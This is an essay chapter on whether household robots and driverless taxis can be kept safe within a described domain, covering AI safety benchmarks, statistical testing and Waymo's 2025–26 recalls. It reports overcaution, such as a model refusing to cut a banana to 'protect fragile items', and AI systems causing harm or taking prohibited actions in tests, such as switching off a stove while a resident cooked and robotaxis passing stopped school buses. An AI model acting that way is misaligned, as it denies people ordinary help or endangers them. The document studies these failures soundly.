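Another objection to the step about listing is that the ways to get hurt at home may be endless, but the kinds of injury are few and familiar. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that preventable causes killed nearly a quarter of a million people in the United States in 2023. Typically over half of such deaths happen in homes, and the main causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Hospitals already sort injuries by diagnosis in a national reporting system. If harm falls into a short list of classes, an engineer might define the domain by those classes and ignore the endless ways they can happen.

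But "poisoning" is the name of an outcome, and the robot needs to recognize the situation before the outcome. Jindal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how well AI models connect a situation to the injury it could cause. In one scenario, based on a real hospital report, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The models had to choose the most likely injury from four options, say how severe it would be, and say how a proposed action would affect the danger.

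The best models of September 2025 named the right type of injury from written descriptions 92.3% of the time on average. But the top score was 74% for judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the danger, which is what a robot most needs to know. Accuracy was also lower on video than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5. In another test, the models saw pictures and a stated limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum weight, and had to point at objects that respected it. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

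Newer models probably do better, but the test was in some ways easy, since Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their human raters disagreed. The classes also come from accidents that people have had without robots. A robot may cause familiar injuries in new ways, such as a burn from a pan that it put down in an odd place, and we can't tell from 2023 hospital records how common those will be. The classes help engineers decide what to look for, but they don't give the robot a condition that it can check.

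### Working out the rules on the spot

If nobody can write all the rules beforehand, perhaps the robot can work them out from its camera's view of the room. Large AI models have learned a lot of common sense about kitchens, and most would identify milk near a power strip as a hazard. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the idea that dangers have to be listed, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

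*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tests called ASIMOV. For some of the questions, a model proposed a worrying change to an ordinary home or office scene, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator added it to the image. The model then wrote instructions for the new scene, some harmless and some not. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. People marked instructions as desirable or undesirable, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match theirs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, scored 83.6% without any written rules.

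The team also had models write rules, which they collected into "constitutions", lists in plain language that go in front of each question. To find the gaps, a model invented a case that broke a rule, added an amendment to deal with it, and then looked for another case. This is more or less McCarthy's rowboat, automated. After ten rounds, one constitution of 128 rules had grown from 12,520 characters to 297,982, and its score had gone from 85.6% to 87.7%. Asimov's own Three Laws got worse with ten rounds of amendment, falling from 85.1% to 81.5%. (The team's headline figure of 84.3% averages the 87.7% with a score from trials in which a prompt told the model to swap good and bad.)

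Some failures were the kind that lead people to switch a robot off. In a live trial over a video call, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule required it to protect fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that interpreting any rule takes common sense. Their scores suggest that adding exceptions to written rules helps only a little. The scores don't measure how often a robot would hurt someone, since no robot carried out the instructions and the team deliberately made some of the questions hard.

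Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, made a moving robot obey rules that a model had only just inferred. Their system, CORE, is the one behind the 30 trials with a four-legged robot that Tsai and colleagues describe. It repeats three steps as the robot moves:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, writes rules about the current camera image. It has four relations to work with: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. AROUND(wet floor sign), for example, marks the area round the sign as unsafe.
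2. A second model finds those objects in the image, and the system projects the safe and unsafe areas onto a grid of the floor with cells 20 centimetres wide. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations that fall in it are safe ones.
3. A controller changes the robot's intended movement as little as it can while keeping the robot inside the safe area.

The third step uses a function *h*(*x*), the distance from the robot's position *x* to the edge of the safe area, which is positive inside and negative outside. The controller allows only movements for which

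d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.25 *h*.

Far from the edge, *h* is large and the robot can approach quickly. The permitted speed of approach falls as *h* shrinks and reaches zero at the edge.

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In half of them, the robot's ordinary controller steered it towards somewhere it shouldn't go, such as an area closed off by a line of cones. CORE, which writes its description of a place on the spot, kept the robot out in 28 of those 30 trials and let it finish 29 of the 30 harmless ones. Rules that a language model had written in advance, without seeing the place, stopped the robot in only 5 of the 30 dangerous trials, and plain obstacle avoidance stopped it in none. Given the true rules for each place, the system stopped the robot in 29. These results bear directly on the sceptic's argument, because the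 descriptions written on the spot worked much better than the general one written beforehand.

The real robot did somewhat worse in a laboratory, succeeding in 13 of 15 trials of each kind, mostly because of misplaced boundaries and misidentified objects. In simulation, the vision-language model sometimes noticed a hazard too late. The model took 4.1 seconds for each judgement, and on 100 still images it got 85% of the unsafe areas right. A robot walking at half a metre a second covers two metres in that time, and an arm can pull a pitcher off a table in much less than four seconds.

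Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90% of its trips safely. It holds only if they have correctly estimated how often the model detects a hazard, and if no hazard appears where the robot already stands. They based their estimate on the 100 images from their own experimental set-up. Up to one unsafe trip in ten would also be unacceptable in a house with a toddler. CORE's rules concern only where on the floor the robot may go, and its four relations cannot express that a cup is full or that a cord runs through a handle. None of the trials took place inside a home.

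Zhu and colleagues' tests are closer to household work. They had six leading models from autumn 2026 control robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. In one task, the robot has to put a cup on a coaster with a laptop in between. They counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm. Without extra protection, harm rates ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. The models handled dangerous requests and unexpected events moderately well, but did poorly when a harmless request could be carried out in a dangerous way, which is the case that a description of allowed tasks is least likely to catch.

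Zhu and colleagues then added a written safety policy and a fast second model, which checked the task, each action, and each step that the robot couldn't undo, such as opening the gripper. GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2% to zero over 276 simulated runs. On the physical arm, four of the five models tested caused no harm and finished 11 of the 13 tasks. None of the four completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Weaker models still did harm with the protection in place, partly because they moved the arm badly. Grok 4.7 did harm in 38% of its physical runs.

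These results are much better than those from 2025. They make it hard to argue that only a list could capture dangerous combinations, because nobody gave GPT-6 Astra a list of everything that mustn't get wet. However, the same team wrote both the hazards and the safety policy, so the tests are weaker evidence about hazards that nobody on the team had in mind. Thirteen physical tasks on a black tabletop are also a small basis for any claim about homes.

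The companies that make such models are cautious too. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's planning model for robots, released in July 2026, stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version of the ASIMOV tests alongside it, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Yet in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. That would seem to include clearing a table with a bread knife and a hot pan on it.

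Inferring rules on the spot also changes what a maker has to prove. An engineer can use a written condition such as "no object over 2 kg" to determine which situations are inside the domain. When a model judges each scene as it comes, nobody can tell by inspecting the model which scenes it will judge correctly. The maker can still estimate the model's error rate, but only by choosing some homes and requests to test it on.

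## What testing a sample of homes can show

A robot maker could estimate how often its robot causes harm in homes without first describing those homes. It would pick homes at random from those it means to serve, let the occupants ask for whatever they like, count the harms, and calculate how high the rate could be in the homes it never visited. The number of homes hardly matters, just as a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters has a sampling error of about three percentage points whether the country has one million voters or a hundred million. If lamp cords catch round pitcher handles in one home in fifty, they will do so in roughly one test home in fifty, even if no engineer has ever thought of it.

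On this reply, homes do vary without end, but the question becomes how many of them a maker has to test, rather than whether anyone can describe them. That number can be calculated.

### Long runs without harm

Suppose the robot has some unknown chance *p* of causing harm on each request. The chance that it gets through *N* independent requests without harm is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is large, a long clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. To find the largest *p* that the clean run still leaves plausible, a tester can ask which value would produce such a run only one time in twenty:

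(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*.

The rule of three in statistics puts the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at about three divided by the number of trials, when none of them caused harm. The limit is about one in a hundred after 300 harmless table clearings, and about one in a million after three million. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but if it were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty series of that length would be free of harm.

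A hundred test homes, each making 20 requests a day, would need 1,500 days, or just over four years, to reach three million requests, even if no harm occurred. A maker can design a test that tolerates one harm, but the test then needs about 4.7/*p* requests instead of 3/*p*, and the maker has to choose that design beforehand. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains, for cars, that a tester who extends a failed test until it passes becomes more likely to approve a bad system. If the failure is serious, the engineers have to modify the system and start a new test.

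### What the calculation takes for granted

The limit applies only to the population of homes that the tester sampled. 1X has been giving priority to its own employees' homes, and Figure ran its trials in rented ones. A humanoid company is unlikely to employ many 85-year-olds who live alone, and a home rented for a trial probably has no toddler in it. The housing association with 6,000 flats could do better by picking 40 at random. If the robot caused no harm in any of them, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 7.5%, or 450 flats, on the share where it does cause harm. Some tenants will refuse, though, and if they are mostly people with large dogs or a sick relative, the sample will underrepresent those flats without anyone noticing.

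A test needs to sample what people ask the robot to do as much as it samples their homes. A test team that brings its own list of chores samples only the homes. The occupants have to make the requests themselves, for long enough that they are using the robot normally rather than showing it off.

Requests in the same home also resemble one another. Suppose a hundred homes each make 1,000 requests and nothing goes wrong. If all 100,000 requests were independent, the upper limit would be one harm in about 33,000. But if the harm depends on something that a home either has or lacks, such as an oxygen cylinder by the bed, the maker has really run a hundred trials, and up to 3% of homes could still be dangerous. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With *m* requests per home and a correlation *ρ* between requests in the same home, the effective number of trials is

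*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With an invented but modest *ρ* of 0.05, the 100,000 requests count for about 1,960, and the limit rises to one harm in about 650. Ten thousand homes making ten requests each would count for about 69,000. So a maker with a fixed budget learns much more from many homes visited briefly than from a few visited for months. (Sinha and colleagues say something similar about training data, where breadth of coverage matters more than sheer volume.)

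The calculation also assumes that homes and the way people behave in them stay the same. A trial that runs from May to August misses winter candles and the glass ornaments hung at toddler height on a Christmas tree. People's behavior changes too, partly because of the robot. An occupant who has watched it clear the table without trouble for six weeks may start leaving the child in the room with it, which nobody did during the trial.

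Finally, the robot has to stay the same throughout the test. Strictly, three million clean requests are evidence only about the version that handled them, so a maker who updates the learned model every month never finishes a four-year test. Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting figures from an earlier system so that they could count, with less weight, as evidence for a new one.

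Each of these conditions can be met. Random sampling and independence mainly take money and time. Drift and updates are harder to deal with because they undermine evidence that was sound when the maker collected it.

### Kinds of situation that haven't come up yet

The rule of three uses only the count of harms. A test also records what the robot encountered, and that record can help estimate how much it has yet to encounter. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this kind of estimate while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park.

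Suppose a maker logs 10,000 situations, sorts them into kinds, and finds that 800 kinds occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 800/10,000, or 8%, of new situations will be of a kind that isn't in the log. If one record is removed from the log at random, its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind occurred once, which is true of 800 records in 10,000. The next situation is in almost the same position as the removed record.

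If kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in *N* situations is the sum over all kinds of *N* *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by *N* gives the sum of *p*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the probability that the *N*th situation is of a kind not seen in the first *N* − 1.

This goes some way towards answering Poddey and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can know whether a sample reflects everything relevant. An engineer can't say what is missing, but can estimate how much is. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning systems in use and extends it from kinds that never occurred to kinds that occurred too seldom to support a claim of reliability. By the same reasoning as before, the share of new situations whose kind has come up fewer than three times is about

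(*N*₁ + 2*N*₂ + 3*N*₃) / *N*,

where *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ are the numbers of kinds seen once, twice and three times. If the log above also held 300 kinds seen twice and 150 seen three times, the share would be 18.5%. A maker could use a figure like that to decide how often the robot ought to decline.

The estimate's weakness is that it depends on how situations are sorted into kinds. If "moving a lamp" is a single kind, the robot has seen it hundreds of times, and the lamp whose cord runs through a pitcher handle counts as familiar. If the log has a separate kind for every arrangement of cords, cups and bystanders, nearly every situation is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Someone has to choose a level of detail, and the estimate is informative only if situations of the same kind are about equally dangerous. It also measures novelty rather than danger, and most of the 8% will be harmless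 things like an unfamiliar brand of cereal.

### Many rare surprises

Makers usually test a robot, fix what went wrong, and test again. Philip Koopman, who drew up the list of driving factors with Fratrik, argued in his 2018 paper *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* that this cycle may never make an automated vehicle safe enough. The argument applies equally to home robots.

Suppose the robot meets one dangerous surprise every 1,000 hours. That average is compatible with very different numbers of kinds of surprise:

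| | 10 kinds | 100,000 equally rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind turns up once in | 10,000 hours | 100 million hours |
| Surprises in 100,000 hours of testing | About 100 | About 100 |
| Different kinds among them | 10 | About 100 |
| Share of the problem removed by fixing ten kinds | 100% | 0.01% |
| Surprise rate after fixing every kind found | None | One every 1,001 hours |

The right-hand column shows a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many individually rare events together account for a large share of the probability. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes the same comparison using miles driven. He considers a car that meets a surprise every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the car meets each about ten times during testing. If there are 100,000 kinds, it meets only 1% of them, and fixing those improves the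 car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

The two columns have the same total number of surprises, but their Good–Turing estimates are very different. With ten kinds, each kind occurs about ten times and almost none occurs just once, so the estimated share of future surprises that will be of new kinds is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, the hundred surprises are nearly all different, and the estimate is close to 100%. If a maker publishes how many times each kind of failure occurred, rather than only the total, outsiders can therefore judge whether further fixing is likely to help.

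Real homes presumably lie somewhere between the columns. If half the surprises come from ten common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones, the first round of fixes halves the rate to one surprise every 2,000 hours, and the next round barely changes it. Koopman called this levelling-off a ceiling. He didn't claim to have proved that roads have a heavy tail, and the slide introducing the idea has a question mark after the phrase.

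The objection does not invalidate the rule of three. A fair test measures the overall failure rate correctly however many kinds of surprise there are, because rare surprises turn up in the sample in proportion to their combined probability. A robot that passes a three-million-request test has therefore passed with rare surprises included. The heavy tail of rare surprises may, however, prevent developers from getting a robot to that standard by repairing one failure at a time.

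The other limit is that the arithmetic assumes each fix removes one kind. Some fixes would remove thousands, such as slowing the robot's arm or giving it a general understanding of why liquids are dangerous near electricity. Koopman allowed for this in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), the post announcing his paper. He accepted that engineers can generalize from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situation, and criticized a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Eight years later, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he is more pessimistic. He writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars discovering that there are too many rare cases to catch them all, and that retraining a learned model on a failure doesn't always fix it. Many of these cases are combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on a stop sign's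 pole may be a pedestrian or a construction worker holding the sign up.

How well results from a sample of homes carry over to other homes depends on whether robots learn general principles or only specific cases. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs with the protections that Zhu and colleagues added, which suggests that one change can sometimes deal with many dangers. By the rule of three, this result is still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 1.1% in tasks like the ones tested.

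Events too rare to show up in testing can happen often once many robots are sold. If an event happens once in a million hours of robot work, a fleet of 100,000 robots, each working 10 hours a week, will work 52 million hours a year and meet the event about 52 times. A hundred test robots on the same schedule would work 52,000 hours a year, which gives them roughly a 5% chance of meeting it. To show with 95% confidence that the event happens less than once in a million hours, they would have to work three million hours without meeting it, which would take about 58 years. Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery. A study of a million Powerball tickets would probably include no grand prize, although the grand prize is why people buy tickets.

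### Robots in homes they had never seen

Published tests are much smaller than this, and most of them measure whether the robot finished the job. Physical Intelligence ran every test of its 2025 model π0.5 in surroundings absent from its training data. It used mock homes to compare versions of the model under controlled conditions, and three real homes for the most realistic final evaluation. That was a serious test of whether the skills transfer, but three homes can say very little about homes in general. Even if the company had drawn them at random and the robot had worked perfectly in all three, the result would be compatible with failure in up to 63% of homes. (The rule of three is too crude for so few trials. The exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/3).)

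Figure's 2026 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes were ten times as large. Thirty homes without any harm would lower the limit to roughly one home in ten, but the trials tested chores such as making beds, which involve few knives and no hot pans. Their best-supported finding is that the company's data on human behaviour helped the robot handle new places, since the version of the model trained without that data did far worse.

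Simulation makes it easy to vary the home, and *HomeLoop* (2026) shows how much that can change the result. In its simulation, an AI model controls a robot that works alongside connected household devices. The paper tested Google's Gemma in a main house and then in ten others, where it attempted 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program had already shown to be possible. If Gemma had passed the same tasks in those houses as in the main one, it would have passed 105 combinations (60.3%), but it passed 73 (42.0%). It failed nine of the 11 tasks it had passed in the main house in at least one of the others.

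The safety results differed more between the main house and the other homes. Gemma never took a prohibited action in the main house, but it did in 15 episodes in the other homes, about one in twelve. In seven of the eight homes that included the relevant task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. Testing only the main house would have missed this failure.

That failure was common, so even a small sample of homes would have exposed it. If a failure affects a share *q* of homes, the chance that it appears in none of *n* randomly chosen homes is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A failure that affects seven homes in eight has a one in 64 chance of being missed in a test of two homes. A failure that affects one home in a hundred has a 90% chance of being missed in a test of ten. Testing a modest number of homes is therefore a very good way to find common defects but a poor way to find rare ones.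 Koopman notes that simulation for cars tests only what somebody thought to put in it, and simulated homes have the same limitation.

An average over tasks can mislead as badly as a test in a single house. *RoboCasa365* (2026) is a large set of simulated household tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a robot-control model that learned partly from video, is among the newest systems tested on it, with 50 attempts per task. ZimaBlue averaged 78.1% success on single-skill tasks it had seen in training, but it closed the fridge in 96% of attempts and turned off the stove in only 46%. On longer tasks, it scrubbed a cutting board in 90% of attempts, loaded a dishwasher in 54%, seared meat in 16% and packed identical lunches in 6%. Among the single-skill tasks seen in training, the best model in *RoboCasa365* also did worst on turning off the stove and closing the blender lid, which its developers attribute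 to the precision these tasks need.

These figures show that "78% success" is almost meaningless for an occupant, because the number depends on how often people ask for each task. They also show that failures are not necessarily concentrated where they would do the least harm.

If performance levels off as robots train in more homes, that does not show that homes are alike. Physical Intelligence set out to measure how well π0.5 generalized as the number of distinct training environments grew. Suppose a maker trains on 50, 100 and 200 homes and sees success in new homes go from 70% to 80% to 81%. The 100 homes may contain nearly everything that matters, with the remaining failures coming from the robot's hands. But a heavy tail of rare situations would produce the same curve. Once the model has learned the common situations, each extra home adds a few rare ones that hardly ever recur, so success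 in new homes barely rises even though the model has not seen most of the variety.

Examining the failures can help distinguish these explanations for a flat curve. If the robot keeps dropping wet glasses in home after home, the homes are alike in the way that matters and the maker needs a better gripper. If each failure is new, the flat curve is the kind of ceiling Koopman describes. Either way, a curve of success rates can't show a harm that happens once in 10,000 requests, because that harm would change the success rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

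A robot can also complete a task unsafely or fail it safely. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips with so much force that it crushes them. The robot has done what it planned, and a test that checks only where the bag ends up will record a success. A robot that stops and asks for help has failed the task without hurting anyone. Tsai and colleagues want household robots to keep to their safety requirements even when they don't complete a task, but a success rate counts safe non-completion together with dangerous failures. In *RoboCasa365*'s meat-searing task, the model often failed to turn on the burner properly or tried to turn on the wrong one. A cold pan and a lit burner under a tea towel would both count as failed attempts.

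A useful report would therefore give at least two numbers for each home, the share of requests completed and the share that caused harm, using an agreed definition of harm. Measuring harm takes far more trials than measuring completion. Fifty attempts are enough to tell a 46% completion rate from a 90% one, but fifty without harm show only that the harm rate is probably below about 6%.

### How the car industry handles unknown hazards

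Carmakers have had to turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. Their standard, ISO 21448, deals with harm from systems in which nothing is broken. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The standard covers road vehicles in series production, not home robots, but a robot whose motors and sensors all work could similarly cause harm by putting tablets in a drawer within a child's reach.

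The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can study the known hazardous scenarios one by one. For the unknown ones, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The combined risk of the unknown scenarios matters rather than their number, since a million of them might together be less dangerous than a single common one. So the standard doesn't require a complete description of the road.

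The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics.
2. Turn it into a validation target, such as so many hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.
3. Run the test in conditions that cover the scenarios the vehicle can reasonably expect to meet.
4. After release, keep checking whether the estimate was right.

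In the standard's worked example, the second step uses the formula *τ* = −ln(*α*)/*A*, where *A* is the highest acceptable incident rate, *α* is the accepted chance of passing a system with a higher rate, and *τ* is the distance to drive without an incident. When *α* is 0.05, this is the rule of three rearranged, *τ* ≈ 3/*A*.

The first step is hard to apply to homes. In the worked example, false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Betschinske and colleagues show how engineers get that rate by dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. Hospitals count burns, but it is hard to see where a robot maker would find the number of hours that people spend carrying hot pans. Without that number, the maker cannot set a value of *A* that means "no worse than a person".

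The standard also suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). But in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that its main requirements never oblige a maker to quantify risk. They also note that its definition of harm covers injury to people but not damage to property. Under that definition, a home robot that flooded the flat below without injuring anyone would have caused no harm.

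Heavy tails are as much of a problem here as in Koopman's table. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards to be confident may be unaffordable, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

One way to shorten the test is to count a dangerous behaviour that happens more often than the injury. Suppose society would accept one burn in ten million hours of robot work. If somebody is nearby in one in ten of the cases where the robot drops something hot, can't get out of the way in one in five of those, and is burned in half of those, then one drop in a hundred causes a burn. The robot may then drop something hot once in 100,000 hours, and the maker needs 300,000 test hours without a drop instead of 30 million without a burn. Putze and colleagues object that this omits the other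 ways the robot can burn someone, which all have to fit within the same limit. They add that the probabilities depend on the system. A robot that clears the table while the family is still sitting there will have people nearby much more often than one that waits.

Another method measures separately how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the robot fails in it. A maker could put cameras in ordinary homes, without a robot, and find with 97.5% confidence that a child comes within reach of someone carrying a hot pan in at most one request in a thousand. It could then stage that situation in a laboratory with a child-sized dummy. About 3,700 stagings without contact would show, with the same confidence, that the robot makes contact at most one time in a thousand. Multiplying the two limits gives a contact rate of at most one in a million requests, with at least 95% confidence, for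 a tiny fraction of the three million requests. This holds only if the dummy is a fair stand-in for a child and children behave the same way around a robot as around a person.

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches of this general kind, including simulation and tests of chosen scenarios, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Tests of home robots have the same limit, because engineers can stage only hazards that they have imagined or that have already happened somewhere. They can stage the child and the hot pan thousands of times in a laboratory, but for hazards nobody has foreseen, such as the cord and the pitcher, the maker still needs the three million requests in real homes.

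## Whether roads were ever bounded

Driverless taxis are the largest trial so far of the idea that a machine can be safe inside a stated domain. People who think homes cannot be bounded usually contrast them with roads, where they believe a boundary worked. That comparison is useful only if the boundary did hold on roads, and driverless taxis now have enough of a record to check.

### Why a road looks easier to describe than a kitchen

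Engineers building a self-driving car start with much of the road already described. Governments publish traffic law and standardize signs, signals and lane markings, so a stop sign in Phoenix looks like one in Atlanta. Nearly all drivers have passed a test on those rules. A company can drive every street in its service area and build a detailed map before it carries a passenger. The car itself only has to keep its lane, change lanes, turn, merge, give way, stop and park.

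Limiting speed helps a great deal, because a car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared from speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. With firm braking of 7 m/s², that is about 9 metres from 25 mph and about 60 metres from 65 mph. Cars kept off fast roads therefore need to detect obstacles reliably over a braking distance about a seventh as long. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, points out that no AI can make a car brake faster than its speed, mass and grip on the road allow. A speed limit therefore still helps when the learned model is wrong.

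SAE J3016 defines a level 4 car as one that does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A level 5 car would do so under all conditions, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Exponent adds that a level 4 system must be able to stay within its domain.

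### Waymo's domain on paper and on the street

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs a level 4 taxi service and has to file its domain with California's regulators. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the version that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025:

- **Roads:** every type, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways
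- **Speed:** all speed limits
- **Hours:** all times of day and night
- **Weather:** all rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road
- **Area:** mapped parts of Northern and Southern California

Apart from the limits of the map, Waymo's definition of its domain excludes only "widespread" snow and ice. Waymo doesn't quantify "widespread", so two engineers could disagree about whether a half-cleared street is inside the domain.

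The tighter limits come from another part of the filing, in which Waymo reserves the right to change the operating limits of some or all of its cars at any time. It might restrict the cars at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for something like a safe stop, if they meet conditions outside the current limits. The filed domain itself excludes very little, but Waymo can change the domain its cars work in from one day to the next.

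Waymo's working domain grew quickly in 2026. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 in November. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that the company added that area to five existing service areas within a week in late October. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, citing state data that Robotaxi Tracker compiled. Before starting driverless service in a new area, Waymo validates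 the cars there, first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads.

### What went wrong inside the domain

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus extends its stop arm. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped bus, and Waymo recalled its software that month. The district also tried to help train the cars to stop, but this didn't work, according to a March 2026 WIRED report cited by Koopman. Stop arms are among the most standard objects on the road, so the failure didn't come from an unusual situation that nobody had listed.

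On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it says they got through more than 7,000 that day. But some cars also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

Flooding caused a different kind of failure. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, federal regulators found that Waymo's cars might slow for standing water on faster roads without stopping. In terms of the four-step argument, the car detected that conditions were wrong but didn't reach a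 safe state. Waymo recalled the software, and in May it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather.

The freeway failures lasted longest. In April 2026 several Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps, and more entered construction zones in May. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* put the total at 13 incidents. The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gave two causes, and better detection would fix only the first. Some cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, while others had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

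Waymo later put its cars back on freeways, and the incidents resumed. Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In November, a car on Interstate 280 also tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. From November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and fixes, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in its other markets.

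The second November recall covered cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* notes that police sometimes need drivers to follow an officer's directions instead of the posted rules. Traffic law makes roads easier to describe, but it also lets an officer override its other rules with a hand signal.

All of this happened inside the filed domain, where buses stop on city streets, traffic lights lose power, heavy rain causes floods, and freeways have roadworks. The company had said its cars were designed for these conditions, and then found that the cars weren't reliable in some of them.

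### Remote assistants as an admission

Koopman reads this record as a sign that the industry has given up on handling every situation automatically and doesn't like to say so. His evidence is that robotaxis rely on remote assistants, people in an office whom a car contacts when its software is uncertain what to do. He thinks robotaxis aren't viable for general use without remote assistants, except within very tight limits, and that catching enough of the rare cases will easily take a decade, if anyone can do it at all.

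On his account, a robotaxi is really a hybrid of computer and human driver, and its safety depends on four conditions:

1. The car has to recognize that it needs help. Learned models tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they haven't met before.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
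3. The assistant needs enough time and control to sort the problem out. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car remotely.
4. The assistant has to be right. If a car asks whether a light is red and gets the wrong answer, it has no way of correcting the mistake.

Koopman writes that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. The construction zones fit the first, because a car that doesn't recognize a closure doesn't request help with it. The power cut fits the third. The flood fits less well, since the car had detected the water and could have stopped without help.

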